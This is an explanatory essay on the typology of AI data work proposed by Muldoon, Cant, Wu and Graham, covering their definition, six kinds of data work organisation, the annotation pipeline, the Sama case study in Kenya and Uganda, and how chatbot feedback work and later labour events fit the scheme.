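# The typology of AI data work by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and co-authors

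## What is AI data work, and why did the authors propose the term?

Software for self-driving cars learns to recognise other vehicles, pedestrians and road signs from pictures that people have labelled. A worker opens a photograph of a street, draws a rectangle around each car, cyclist and pedestrian, and names it. On more detailed projects, the worker assigns every pixel to an object. Adding labels to data so that a model can learn from it is called annotation. It is the largest part of AI data work, which is the human labour of preparing data for machine learning and checking what trained models produce.

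The labels matter because supervised learning, the most common method, depends on them. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) explain the method in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* using pictures of dogs. Developers give a program many images, each tagged "dog" or "other". The program infers a rule for tagging images, and the developers test that rule on new ones. The more accurate the original tags, the better the rule works on new images. A car's software also has to recognise a dog crossing the road, where a mistake could be fatal.

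People were far better than computers at such tasks when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, in November 2005. In its launch notice, *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), the company gave the example of identifying objects in photographs, which it said children can do before they learn to speak. Computers have since caught up on the easy cases. By 2020, Tubaro and colleagues report, clients wanted people for the finer detail, which cost more. Sorting an image into a category cost one or two cents, drawing rectangles on it cost less than ten cents, and labelling it pixel by pixel cost a few dollars.

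Most large technology companies pay others to do this work. James Muldoon, Callum Cant, Boxi Wu and Mark Graham explain why in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (2024). AI companies often lack the staff and expertise to label data accurately at the scale their models require. Their engineers could do some of it, but that would take expensive specialists away from work that needs their training, and full-time annotators in the United States or Europe cost more than annotators in lower-wage countries. The four authors also cite an estimate that collecting, organising and annotating data takes up 80% of the hours on an AI project. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a report by the research firm Cognilytica that CloudFactory, which sells annotation services, hosts on its website.

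*Big Data & Society* published the paper in March 2024, when Muldoon and Cant were at Essex Business School and Wu and Graham were at the Oxford Internet Institute. They asked what types of organisation carry out data work, and what connected steps turn data into a dataset that a machine learning model can use. They answered the first question with a table of six types of organisation, and the second with a sequence of stages they called the AI data pipeline. Both answers depend on some agreement about which work counts as data work, and the authors thought the existing vocabulary did not provide it.

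### Four older terms

"Microwork" is the oldest of the terms Muldoon and colleagues reject. In a 2006 talk about Mechanical Turk, Jeff Bezos used it to describe paying someone a penny to say whether a photograph shows a person. Leila Janah, who founded the outsourcing company Sama, then promoted microwork as a way out of poverty for people in East Africa. Scholars came to use the word for small tasks that clients post on a platform as open calls. Any worker can take on a task as an independent contractor, for as little as a few cents. Muldoon and colleagues find the term too broad because many of these tasks, such as consumer surveys, translation and product feedback, have nothing to do with AI.

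A former worker's recollections support them. Kauffman (2026), who relied on Mechanical Turk for full-time work, lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among the jobs on the platform in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. She adds that people often called all of it "data work", so that phrase is no more precise than "microwork" unless someone defines it. Mechanical Turk, the standard example of a microwork platform, has meanwhile closed. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* gave 30 September 2026 as the closing date for the service, which had once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks.

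Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, popularised the term "ghost work" with their 2019 book of that name. They meant the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that users seldom see. The term covers longer and more skilled jobs as well as tiny ones, and includes people who verify customers' accounts, answer queries in a web chat or moderate social media posts. It groups these workers together because they are hidden, often behind opaque employment practices. Muldoon and colleagues want a narrower category, limited to work that goes into making an AI system. Someone who answers customers' chat queries may be as invisible as an annotator and still fall outside this category.

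One problem with the term "crowdwork" is that scholars disagree about its meaning. Some treat it as a synonym for microwork, while Howcroft and Bergvall-Kåreborn's 2019 typology of crowdwork platforms groups online tasks with professional freelancing, services such as Uber and Airbnb, and unpaid creative work. A category that includes both Uber drivers and image annotators is of little help in understanding how companies produce AI.

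"Cloudwork" covers any job that a worker finds through a digital platform and can do from anywhere, unlike food delivery or ride-hailing. The research team had used the term in platform ratings published by Fairwork, an Oxford-based project on working conditions. Muldoon and colleagues now judge it too broad, because it includes illustration and web development, which may have nothing to do with AI, and too narrow, because it leaves out people who annotate data on the premises of an AI company or outsourcing firm.

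The complaint that "microwork" is too narrow is stronger than the complaint that it is too broad. Scholars could fix the breadth by writing "microwork for AI", but no adjective would make a term for remote platform work cover an employee in a Nairobi office. Much of the research had concentrated on platforms, and the authors wanted to draw attention to employees of business process outsourcing (BPO) centres, who carry out part of a client firm's operations.

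### From the function of the work to its organisation

Earlier research had already drawn that contrast between platforms and outsourcing centres. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela and one outsourcing company in Argentina. They found that many clients preferred outsourcing companies, despite considerably higher prices per item, because they expected better data from specialised firms with ordinary managers they could talk to. Miceli and Posada also supplied the "data work" part of the new term, which they defined as the collection, curation, classification, labelling and verification of data, in their case for machine learning.

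Muldoon and colleagues add "AI" to the term "data work" because scholars of healthcare and education use "data work" for the work of people who produce and maintain records in those fields. They acknowledge that the two kinds of work overlap, since data work in a hospital becomes AI data work when it serves an AI system. Their term also covers annotation by a company's own staff, whereas Miceli and Posada reserved "data work" for outsourced labour.

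The main earlier classification sorted the work by what it does for an AI system. Tubaro and colleagues studied platform workers in France in 2017 and 2018, with 908 completed questionnaires from the platform Foule Factory and a series of interviews. They distinguished three functions:

- **Preparation** means generating and annotating data before a model learns from it. Workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. Others circled tomatoes in pictures of salads, and one of them had no idea why.
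- **Verification** means checking the output of a system already in use. One transcriber spent six months listening to recordings of a few seconds each, comparing what users had said with what a virtual assistant had understood, and correcting the errors.
- **Impersonation** means doing the algorithm's job in its place. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had written the software. People also made up to a quarter of the calls placed by Google Duplex, an assistant that books restaurant tables, as of May 2019.

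Tubaro and colleagues designed this scheme to settle whether AI would go on needing such labour. They concluded that it would, since even a mature product needs fresh data and regular checks. Muldoon and colleagues build on that work, but they ask who employs the worker and where the work takes place. If a contractor at home and an employee at Sama each draw a rectangle around the same car, both are doing preparation. But the contractor picked the task from an open call and works alone, while the employee has a supervisor, a training record and colleagues in the same room. Tubaro and colleagues mention such employees near the end of their paper, but their evidence came mostly from platforms.

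The newer scheme's pipeline includes preparation and verification but not impersonation. A person who secretly answers emails for a scheduling assistant is neither preparing a dataset nor evaluating a model's output, unless the company later trains a model on the replies. The French study treated impersonation as a lasting part of the business, so leaving it out makes the newer scheme meaningfully narrower.

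### The definition and its exclusions

Muldoon and colleagues define AI data work as the human labour that supports machine learning through the preparation and evaluation of datasets and model outputs. They add that companies often outsource it to low-paid and marginalised workers, but the definition doesn't require this. A well-paid annotator employed directly by an AI company also does AI data work.

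The definition excludes software developers and machine learning engineers, who design and build the systems. It also excludes social media moderators "whose work does not feed into AI production". Summaries of the paper that list content moderation (deciding whether users' posts break a service's rules) as a task of AI data work therefore get the definition wrong.

Neither boundary is quite sharp. "The typology of AI data work" mentions companies that have their engineers prepare datasets, and an engineer who spends a week labelling images is doing the same work as an annotator. Whether moderators count depends on how their decisions are used. One of the French interviewees checked terrorist videos for 30 hours a week, over several weeks, after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. Tubaro and colleagues discuss this under preparation, because people must judge new kinds of material before software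 can learn to filter it. Under the newer definition, the job would count only if the client used those judgements to build or improve an AI system, which the worker may have no way of knowing.

### The evidence

The authors based their classification of organisations mainly on a literature review. They looked for every kind of company that arranges work fitting their definition, whatever name earlier scholars had given it, and excluded charities and educational bodies. They also drew on three earlier projects by their research team: fieldwork on East African outsourcing between 2010 and 2014, research on remote platform work in eight Asian and African countries between 2014 and 2020, and Fairwork's surveys of 613 cloudworkers in 84 countries since 2020.

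The account of the pipeline relies on research at a single company, Sama. In April and May 2023 researchers visited three of its centres, two in Nairobi, Kenya, and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. Sama specialised in data for computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images and video, and had between 2,000 and 4,000 employees in East Africa at any given time. The researchers watched annotators at work, attended presentations by managers and held 46 interviews with workers and managers.

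Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) explain in *The poverty of ethical AI* that senior managers at Sama invited the team to make a case study of the company. Sama then set up most of the interviews and provided meeting rooms for them. The researchers asked for a mix of genders, roles and day and night shifts, but they do not know what else the company considered when it chose people. Some workers said that management had invited them personally. The 46 interviewees were 26 men and 20 women, and 30 of them held a bachelor's or master's degree.

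To check what they heard, the researchers also found current and former employees without Sama's help and kept their identities from its management. This sample included moderators who had lost their jobs when Sama's work for Meta ended, and workers whose contracts had lapsed during an attempt to form a union. *The poverty of ethical AI* does not give the sample's size.

Although Sama picked the interviewees, the researchers reported low wages and insecure contracts there, which suggests that at least some people spoke freely. The risk for the typology is in its account of the strengths of outsourcing centres, such as close supervision and the handling of several stages in one place. That account relies partly on managers who had an interest in promoting those strengths, and the team made no comparable visits to Sama's competitors for this study.

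Other researchers will not be able to repeat the visits. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the loss of a major client in April 2026. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets.

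## Which kinds of organisation does the typology distinguish, and does the difference matter to workers?

A company that needs a million street photographs labelled can post the work online for anyone to take on, pay an outsourcing firm to do it in an office, or hire its own annotators. Muldoon and colleagues call an organisation that arranges such work a data work institution, whether it uses its own employees or dispersed contractors, and they distinguish six types.

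| | Self-employed contractors | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| External firm, many services | A: generalist platform (Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers) | B: generalist outsourcing centre |
| External firm, AI data work only | C: AI data platform (Appen, IsAHit) | D: AI data outsourcing centre (Sama, CloudFactory) |
| Within the AI company | E: internal data platform (Microsoft's UHRS) | F: internal data service |

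The authors name no company for types B and F.

### How three questions give six types

The table sorts organisations by three criteria. The first is whether they use self-employed people scattered across many places or employees on their own premises. The second is whether they do only AI data work or other jobs as well, such as office administration. The third is whether they are outside suppliers or part of the company developing the AI system.

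Three questions with two answers each would normally give eight types. The table has six because Muldoon, Graham and their co-authors ask about specialisation only for outside suppliers. An outside firm has to decide what to sell and how to train people for it, whereas an internal service does whatever work its one customer has.

The question about workers combines legal status and location, which usually go together but not always. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) report in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* that Sama's staff could work from home when Covid restrictions began in March 2020. They were still employees but no longer shared a building. Internal data services can also include contractors, although the table lists these services under employees.

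Muldoon and colleagues present the six kinds of organisation as ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified categories used for comparison with real cases. One firm that fits poorly therefore doesn't refute the typology, but the typology would be of little use if most firms fitted poorly.

### What clients gain and give up

Generalist platforms such as Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, offered a huge workforce at low cost. Clients divided a job into short tasks and could refuse to pay for poor answers. They didn't have to pay managers, but they had to prepare the data, write the instructions and check the results themselves, for example by measuring how often workers agreed with one another. Few workers had any training in annotating a busy street scene, and clients usually couldn't send bad work back. Thousands of people might see the data, which was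 a problem if it was personal or confidential. Workers had no guaranteed minimum wage and often weren't paid for their work.

Generalist outsourcing centres handle finance, logistics or personnel work and take on annotation too. They charge more than platforms and supervise the work more closely. Managers pass the client's instructions down to the annotators. When quality checkers find a case the instructions don't cover, they report it to the client, who can revise the instructions. Clients can also return a faulty batch with corrections, and the centre's staff remember what they learned for the next batch. Some of this depends on competition, since a client can divide its work among several centres, rank them and reward the best.

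AI data platforms still use self-employed workers who complete tasks alone, but they provide some training. They may require a course before a worker can take on harder tasks, such as labelling lidar data, the three-dimensional scans produced by a car's laser sensors. Appen and IsAHit, for example, market themselves to carmakers. Clients pay more than on a generalist platform and expect greater precision. Some also like the secrecy, because competitors find it harder to see who is working for whom.

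AI data outsourcing centres, such as CloudFactory in Nepal and Sama, which was based in East Africa, both train and supervise their workers. Sama recorded the projects each worker had completed and classified skills by how long they took to learn. Labelling lidar was among the hardest skills. Other workers learned to identify objects that a robot vacuum cleaner might encounter in a home. These records let managers quickly staff large projects with trained people. Sama also suited clients with sensitive data because its employees were verified, worked in a secure building and were bound by non-disclosure agreements. It had its own annotation software, SamaHub, and advertised that machine learning tools made the process two to four times as efficient, a claim the authors did not test.

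Several large technology companies run internal platforms modelled on Mechanical Turk. Microsoft's is the Universal Human Resource System (UHRS), where only employees and authorised partners can post tasks. The workers are recruited by outside vendors and aren't Microsoft employees, but they sign non-disclosure agreements, which protect unreleased products.

Annotators in an internal data service work closest to the engineers, sometimes in the same building, so they come to know the product well. Because an internal service is expensive, AI companies often have an in-house team label a small sample and refine the instructions, then use an outside firm to label the rest.

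### Cases that strain the scheme

Sama, the authors' main example of a specialised outsourcing centre, was once a generalist centre by their own test, because it moderated social media posts as well as doing AI data work. According to Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also Meta's content moderation hub for Africa. It left moderation in 2023, the year of the authors' visits.

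Appen is harder to place. Muldoon and colleagues list it as a platform, but Fairwork (2025), the project that supplied part of their evidence, assessed Appen in the Philippines using its method for outsourcing companies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, also groups Appen with Sama and TELUS Digital as outsourcing firms. These descriptions could be reconciled by applying the types to ways of arranging work, since a large company may use several. Fairwork's (2026) assessment of the company Tinkogroup describes specialised firms that coordinate dispersed workforces across borders, which combines features of both columns.

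Internal and external work can also be hard to tell apart. Grace, a worker, told Tech Policy Press that Sama's staff used Meta's software and apps to work on Meta's AI products. Sama employed them, but Meta's systems organised much of their day. Outside vendors also supply workers for UHRS, a company's own system.

The description of internal platforms also conflicts with the definition of AI data work. It includes people who check text for adult content on UHRS or reviewed posts for Twitter and Facebook on similar systems. Muldoon and his co-authors don't show that these people's decisions fed into AI production, as the definition requires.

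### What employment meant at Sama

Muldoon and colleagues argue that the type of organisation matters to workers because it determines which regulations would protect them and which forms of labour organising would suit them. Contractors spread across many countries can hardly picket together, whereas employees of an outsourcing centre can strike and protest at their workplace. A centre can also house all the data work done for a client. Muldoon and colleagues conclude that bringing the workforce together gives it potential leverage over AI production.

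If so, Sama's employees should have been in a comparatively strong position. The team's companion study, *The poverty of ethical AI*, gives reasons to doubt this, starting with pay. Sama advertised that it paid a living wage, enough for a worker and family to live decently. Its own staff put this at 27,469 shillings a month (about $201) for Kenya in 2022. Muldoon and colleagues saw a payslip with base pay of 23,805 shillings, 13% less. Another employee reported earning 28,000, and a third said newcomers started on 20,000. In Uganda, all the lowest-paid employees who told the team what they earned had base pay below Sama's living wage for Gulu. A senior manager replied that benefits and bonuses brought everyone up to the living wage.

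Senior managers at Sama said that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most of the workers the researchers interviewed had contracts of one or three months, and a few had only a week. Yet many had been at Sama for three to five years. When a project shrank, managers put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another project, sometimes for months. One senior employee had expected to find full-time employment at the company and concluded that "we are essentially just contracting people".

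This weakens the contrast between the table's two columns. A worker with no income between projects bears much the same risk as a contractor on a platform, whatever the contract is called. Some rights also depended on contract renewal. Interviewees described managers who benched pregnant women shortly before their due date so the company would not have to pay for parental leave.

Some evidence favours Sama. One manager estimated that it paid 10–15% above the going rate for outsourcing centres in the region, and employees who had worked elsewhere tended to rate it among the better employers. Some had used their wages to pay off debts, study or support their parents and siblings.

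Atkin and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they assigned people to groups at random. Their trial, which began in 2017, followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's ten-day training course. One group received the training and a referral for a job at Sama, another received only the training, and a control group received neither. About two and a half years later, the referral group earned 37% more than the control group, a figure that *The poverty of ethical AI* rounds to 40%. Women earned 60% more and men 26% more. Training alone did not significantly increase earnings.

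Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably larger than the average. The comparison group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month and had an unemployment rate of 30%, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. A job at Sama could therefore be a large improvement and still pay less than a living wage. The trial did not compare outsourcing centres with platforms, so it can't show which was better for workers.

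The study also took place while Sama was growing. Vota (2026) points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that workers in the study left one at a time, and that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work in the same month.

Sama changed its working conditions after the researchers presented their findings. Fairwork scores employers out of ten, and Sama's score rose from zero in August 2023 to five in December. The company raised base pay to the living wage, made twelve-month contracts standard, set up systems to end unpaid overtime and stopped monitoring workers' screens. Muldoon and colleagues confirmed the changes with some of the workers they had interviewed. Fairwork (2023) counted 24 changes.

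The Oxford Internet Institute reported that Sama earned its five points for pay, working conditions and part of the standard on contracts, so it earned none for management or workers' representation. Two years later, Fairwork (2025) found some further improvement but continuing gaps in the living wage, job security and collective representation. Most of the improvements in 2023 followed an outside assessment that Sama had invited, so they are poor evidence that workers gained leverage by sharing a workplace.

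### Who had leverage over whom?

Content moderators initiated much of the worker organising at Sama. Vota recounts that Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise the Facebook moderators in 2019 and lost his job. His dismissal letter referred to the risk to Sama's relationship with Facebook, while Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

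Most of these people probably fall outside the definition of AI data work. Those who worked for OpenAI may be an exception, since it ran no social network at the time and had more use for their judgements in building its models than in moderating posts. The moderators' experience still supports part of the authors' argument, because people who had worked for the same few contractors in Nairobi found one another and acted together. It is weaker evidence about annotators, whose work is usually less distressing and who may have had fewer grievances in common.

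Managers could also respond easily by letting short contracts lapse, and some contracts did lapse during an attempt to form a union. Replacements were plentiful. Senior managers told the researchers that at any time Sama might have 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had finished its training course and another 1,000 waiting for work.

The client's freedom to leave is an even greater obstacle. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon and colleagues observe that small differences in cost can move a contract "from one side of the world to the other". The typology paper itself recommends outsourcing centres to clients partly because a client can use several at once and make them compete. SOMO's mapping, which relies on public information, suggests that Amazon uses 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A client with several suppliers can keep producing during a strike at one centre.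 Workers should have more leverage where a project takes months to learn and the client would lose time training replacements, but the authors give no case in which annotators used it.

Meta's departure in April 2026 shows how little a centre can do when a large client leaves. Capital FM reported that Sama tried to keep the work, which was annotation and so central to the definition, and failed, which led to the 1,108 redundancy notices in Nairobi. Perrigo reported in TIME that November that Sama had told creditors it was liquidating and had cited lawsuits. That is Sama's own explanation, and the loss of the Meta contract seven months earlier is at least as plausible a cause. If the lawsuits did contribute, they show that workers could put real pressure on their direct employer, but not that they could make the client keep the jobs in Nairobi.

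Dispersed workers have organised more than one would expect from the typology. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day at his laptop annotating pornography for a data labelling company. Contractors who never share an office may still live in the same city, and in February 2026 the association recruited members at a public gathering in the Nairobi Arboretum.

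But an association can have members without having an agreement with an employer. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour standards* reports that, in Fairwork's 2025 ratings, six of 16 online work platforms formally recognised the right to organise, up from two a year earlier. None could show that it was engaging in collective bargaining or shared governance.

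### Which law helps which workers?

The claim about regulation holds up better, because the law does treat contractors and employees differently. Contractors often have to show that they are employees to claim an employee's rights. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only work done in the EU, so it could help someone who labels images in Lyon but not someone who does the same tasks for the same platform in Nairobi.

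Sama's staff didn't need such a presumption because they were already employees. When Meta left, Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act required Sama to notify the workers and the authorities of redundancies, as TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* explains. In July, Ndege (2026) reported in *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* that a Kenyan court had made it harder for employers to justify job cuts. These protections are valuable, but they bind the employer and can't oblige a foreign client to renew its contract. They also offer less to someone whose one-month contract runs out.

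For that reason the companion study also recommends rules for clients. Its example is Germany's Supply Chain Act, in force since January 2023, which required companies to look for human rights risks among their suppliers and set fines of up to eight million euros. Such a law can cover both an annotator at an outsourcing centre and a contractor on a platform, as long as the AI company buys their work from outside. The division between external and internal work may therefore be as important to workers as the one between contractors and employees.

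In Kenya, 184 former moderators are taking the more direct route of suing the client, Meta. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the claim and allowed the case to go to trial, the legal site Conflict of Laws reports. The moderators were still waiting for a ruling in February 2026, when the employment court postponed it again.

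## What stages does the work pass through, and do they fit chatbots?

The other half of the typology sorts work by its stage in the AI data pipeline rather than by employer. Muldoon and colleagues describe six stages: collection, curation, annotation, quality assurance, model training, and a final stage that combines model evaluation with data verification. They wanted to separate kinds of work that earlier studies had often merged, and to show how decisions at one stage affect the next. Many of their examples come from self-driving cars, so this section follows an imaginary batch of footage from a test car through the stages.

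### From footage to a trained model

**Collection.** The carmaker's own test drives would probably supply the footage. AI companies usually record their data, buy it or copy it from the web before bringing it to an outsourcing centre, so collection is a small part of a centre's work. Some Sama employees did collect data. They searched the web to check whether particular products were on sale in particular markets, and compiled the evidence in a database for the client. Gaps at this stage are hard to repair later. If the test cars never drove in snow, the software won't learn what a snowy street looks like, however carefully the footage is labelled.

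**Curation.** The carmaker now has more footage than it can afford to label, and much of it shows an empty road. Data workers use filtering software to pick out a much smaller set of images, those most likely to improve the model. Muldoon and colleagues give the example of choosing images in which objects are clear, well lit and well positioned. This makes annotation more efficient, but a team that always prefers good light will send annotators few pictures of dusk or heavy rain, and the annotators can't see what was left out.

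**Annotation** takes the most time of any stage. The researchers saw Sama's workers use several techniques, which a hypothetical driving project might combine.

| Technique | What the worker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Draws a rectangle around an object | A parked car |
| Polygon | Traces the outline with a many-sided shape | A cyclist leaning into a turn |
| Keypoints | Marks points that show a pose or expression | A pedestrian's joints |
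| Semantic segmentation | Separates areas of the image along their exact edges | Road, kerb and pavement |
| Lines and arrows | Marks a direction | The way a van is heading |
| Lidar annotation | Labels objects in a three-dimensional laser scan | A lorry moving through a junction |

The worker passes on the labeled images. If she misses a child half hidden behind a van, the model will learn from an example with no child labeled there.

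In **quality assurance**, analysts look for wrong labels, missed objects and mistakes about an object's size or direction of travel. They may check a sample or review images that annotators disagreed on. Software can also compare the labels with answers prepared by experts. Many of Sama's analysts were former annotators with a record of accurate work, and they earned slightly more than their old colleagues. Supervisors then checked the analysts' work, and clients ran their own audits.

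Every project at Sama had to aim for at least 95% accuracy, and some clients, especially those building self-driving cars, wanted as much as 98% or 99%. If accuracy means the share of labels that are correct, a sample of 200 labels could contain ten errors at 95% but only two at 99%. The higher threshold put extra pressure on annotators and analysts. Some of the same clients also wanted labels accurate to the pixel, which gave workers more to get wrong. A percentage may not show how serious the errors are, since ten slightly loose boxes around parked cars matter much less than ten missing pedestrians. Muldoon and colleagues don't say whether Sama weighted errors differently.

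**Model training.** Sama returned the finished data to the client, and data workers have little part in this stage. The client's engineers design the model and train it to find patterns that connect the images with the labels. Scattered labeling mistakes may do little harm in a large dataset, but consistent ones are more dangerous. If unclear instructions lead every annotator to label scooter riders as pedestrians, the model will probably make the same mistake.

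**Model evaluation and data verification.** People or software evaluate the model by comparing its predictions with trusted answers, known as gold tasks, or with the predictions of other models. Mistakes in the trusted answers can make a bad model look good. In verification, people review and correct individual predictions or training labels. For a system that monitors drivers from inside the car, for example, someone may have to judge whether a driver looks tired. The corrections can become new training data. The system may also encounter conditions unlike those in its training data, a problem called data drift, and the company then needs new footage.

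Muldoon and colleagues present these stages as an idealised workflow. Real projects often return to earlier stages, and some consist almost entirely of annotation. Lidar projects may need repeated discussion between the client and the centre. Muldoon and colleagues based the stages mainly on image and video work, and they expected the pipeline to differ for language or audio. This reservation is important because the paper was published in March 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for more than a year.

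### Where human feedback fits

A chatbot's first round of training needs no labels. The model learns statistical patterns from a huge quantity of text. For GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, this was about 570 gigabytes. Engineers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a worker ranks them. Engineers typically use many of these rankings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the second model, and repeat the process with new answers.

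Ranking chatbot responses fits the definition of AI data work, which covers the evaluation of model outputs, but the pipeline has no stage for it. Model evaluation measures how well a model performs, whereas rankings go straight back into training, a stage from which data workers are supposed to be mostly absent. The closest match is data verification, since workers' corrections there can also become training data.

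Even that match is imprecise, because a correction requires a right answer. There is one when a worker labels whether a picture contains a cyclist, but two explanations of how a mortgage works may both be good. A 95% accuracy threshold has no obvious meaning when workers choose between them. A quality analyst can check whether a worker followed the client's instructions or agreed with other workers, but agreement doesn't prove the preferred answer is better.

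In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) study how companies produce ChatGPT, from mining the minerals for its chips to discarding old hardware. They quote the 2024 definition unchanged but add "providing human reinforcement for models" to the tasks of data workers. They explain RLHF under model design and development, where they say that engineers do some of the ranking and low-paid annotators do much of it. They therefore treat human feedback as AI data work, as the definition already allowed, but they don't place it in the earlier sequence of stages.

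Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger also repeat the estimate that data work takes up to 80% of project time. They attribute it to "studies", but cite only the Cognilytica report. The report's figure is an industry estimate from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how chatbot developers divide their time.

### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

*The typology of AI data work* gives as its example of data work for ChatGPT a project at Sama, which Perrigo (2023) described in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, and about three dozen workers in three teams labelled them for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The project is a good example of data work behind a chatbot, but it wasn't RLHF, because nobody ranked ChatGPT's answers.

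The project fits the 2024 pipeline surprisingly well. OpenAI supplied the text, junior workers annotated it, and quality analysts checked their labels. OpenAI used the results to build a toxic-language detector, which it later included in ChatGPT, and to try to remove toxic material from training data. Annotation for one model therefore helped with curation for another, a loop that a single line of stages doesn't show.

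Workers judged the same kind of material as content moderators do, but their labels were used to build an AI system, so this was AI data work.

Three employees told Perrigo they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. He calculated that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that OpenAI's fee also covered Sama's other costs.

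Workers had to interpret the material as well as endure it. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence when a character's consent became ambiguous. The document Perrigo saw records no reply. When a worker misses a car in an image, a supervisor can point to it, but here someone had to decide what "sexual violence" covered.

In February 2022, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, work that would belong to the pipeline's first stage. It delivered 1,400 images and soon cancelled all its work for the company, eight months early. Sama said OpenAI had sent extra instructions that referred to illegal categories of image. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect the most serious category and blamed a miscommunication.

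### Does the work need little training?

Muldoon and colleagues conclude that data work tends to consist of repetitive tasks that people can do "without significant training or experience". This is hard to reconcile with their own account of Sama, where lidar work took a long time to learn and clients paid for trained teams, and even harder to reconcile with what has happened since.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the work of Katya, a former journalist. She had moved into content marketing, but AI had since automated much of that work. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data, hired her for a project involving several hundred people. They wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took hours,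 and other workers then reviewed the result.

Dzieza explains the demand for such checklists by comparing software with other professional work. A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, so a model can improve at coding by trial and error. There is no equally simple test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to spell out what good work looks like in their fields.

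By August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) had reported an average rate of $86 an hour, citing Mercor's website. If that average still applied, contractors worked only about an hour and a half a day on average, so a high hourly rate doesn't imply a full-time income. Katya's project stopped two days after she started and was cancelled within the week.

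The work may have changed less than it appears. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) collected 5,770 advertisements for "AI tutors" and similar roles at the platform Mindrift over four months. Grouping those with identical requirements and descriptions left only 144 distinct roles, according to GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*. Many people who had joined the platform waited weeks or months for a task. Counts of advertisements are therefore a poor measure of the demand for specialists.

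A data worker's degree doesn't mean that the task requires one. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the same reporters that in more than ten years of research he had met data workers with master's degrees and doctorates, who were often labelling images for simple systems. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan data worker, said that someone with a PhD who does annotation gets "paid like everybody else".

But Casilli was speaking in 2025, and Mercor's later growth is better evidence than job advertisements because clients paid for the work. Its revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The figures appear in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue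 to contractors.

The claim about training is therefore reasonable for many annotation tasks but wrong about AI data work in general. Companies that hire lawyers or doctors may still provide little training, because these workers acquired their expertise elsewhere. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good pay. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count of roles open to US residents, showed advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026.

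### Will the work still need people?

Muldoon and colleagues also predict that human interpretation will remain an important part of the pipeline, because the real world is complex and keeps changing. They were aware of automation, and mention both Sama's tools and CloudFactory's advertised claim that AI assistance made labelling five times as fast. Such tools can reduce the number of people a project needs while still keeping a person in the process.

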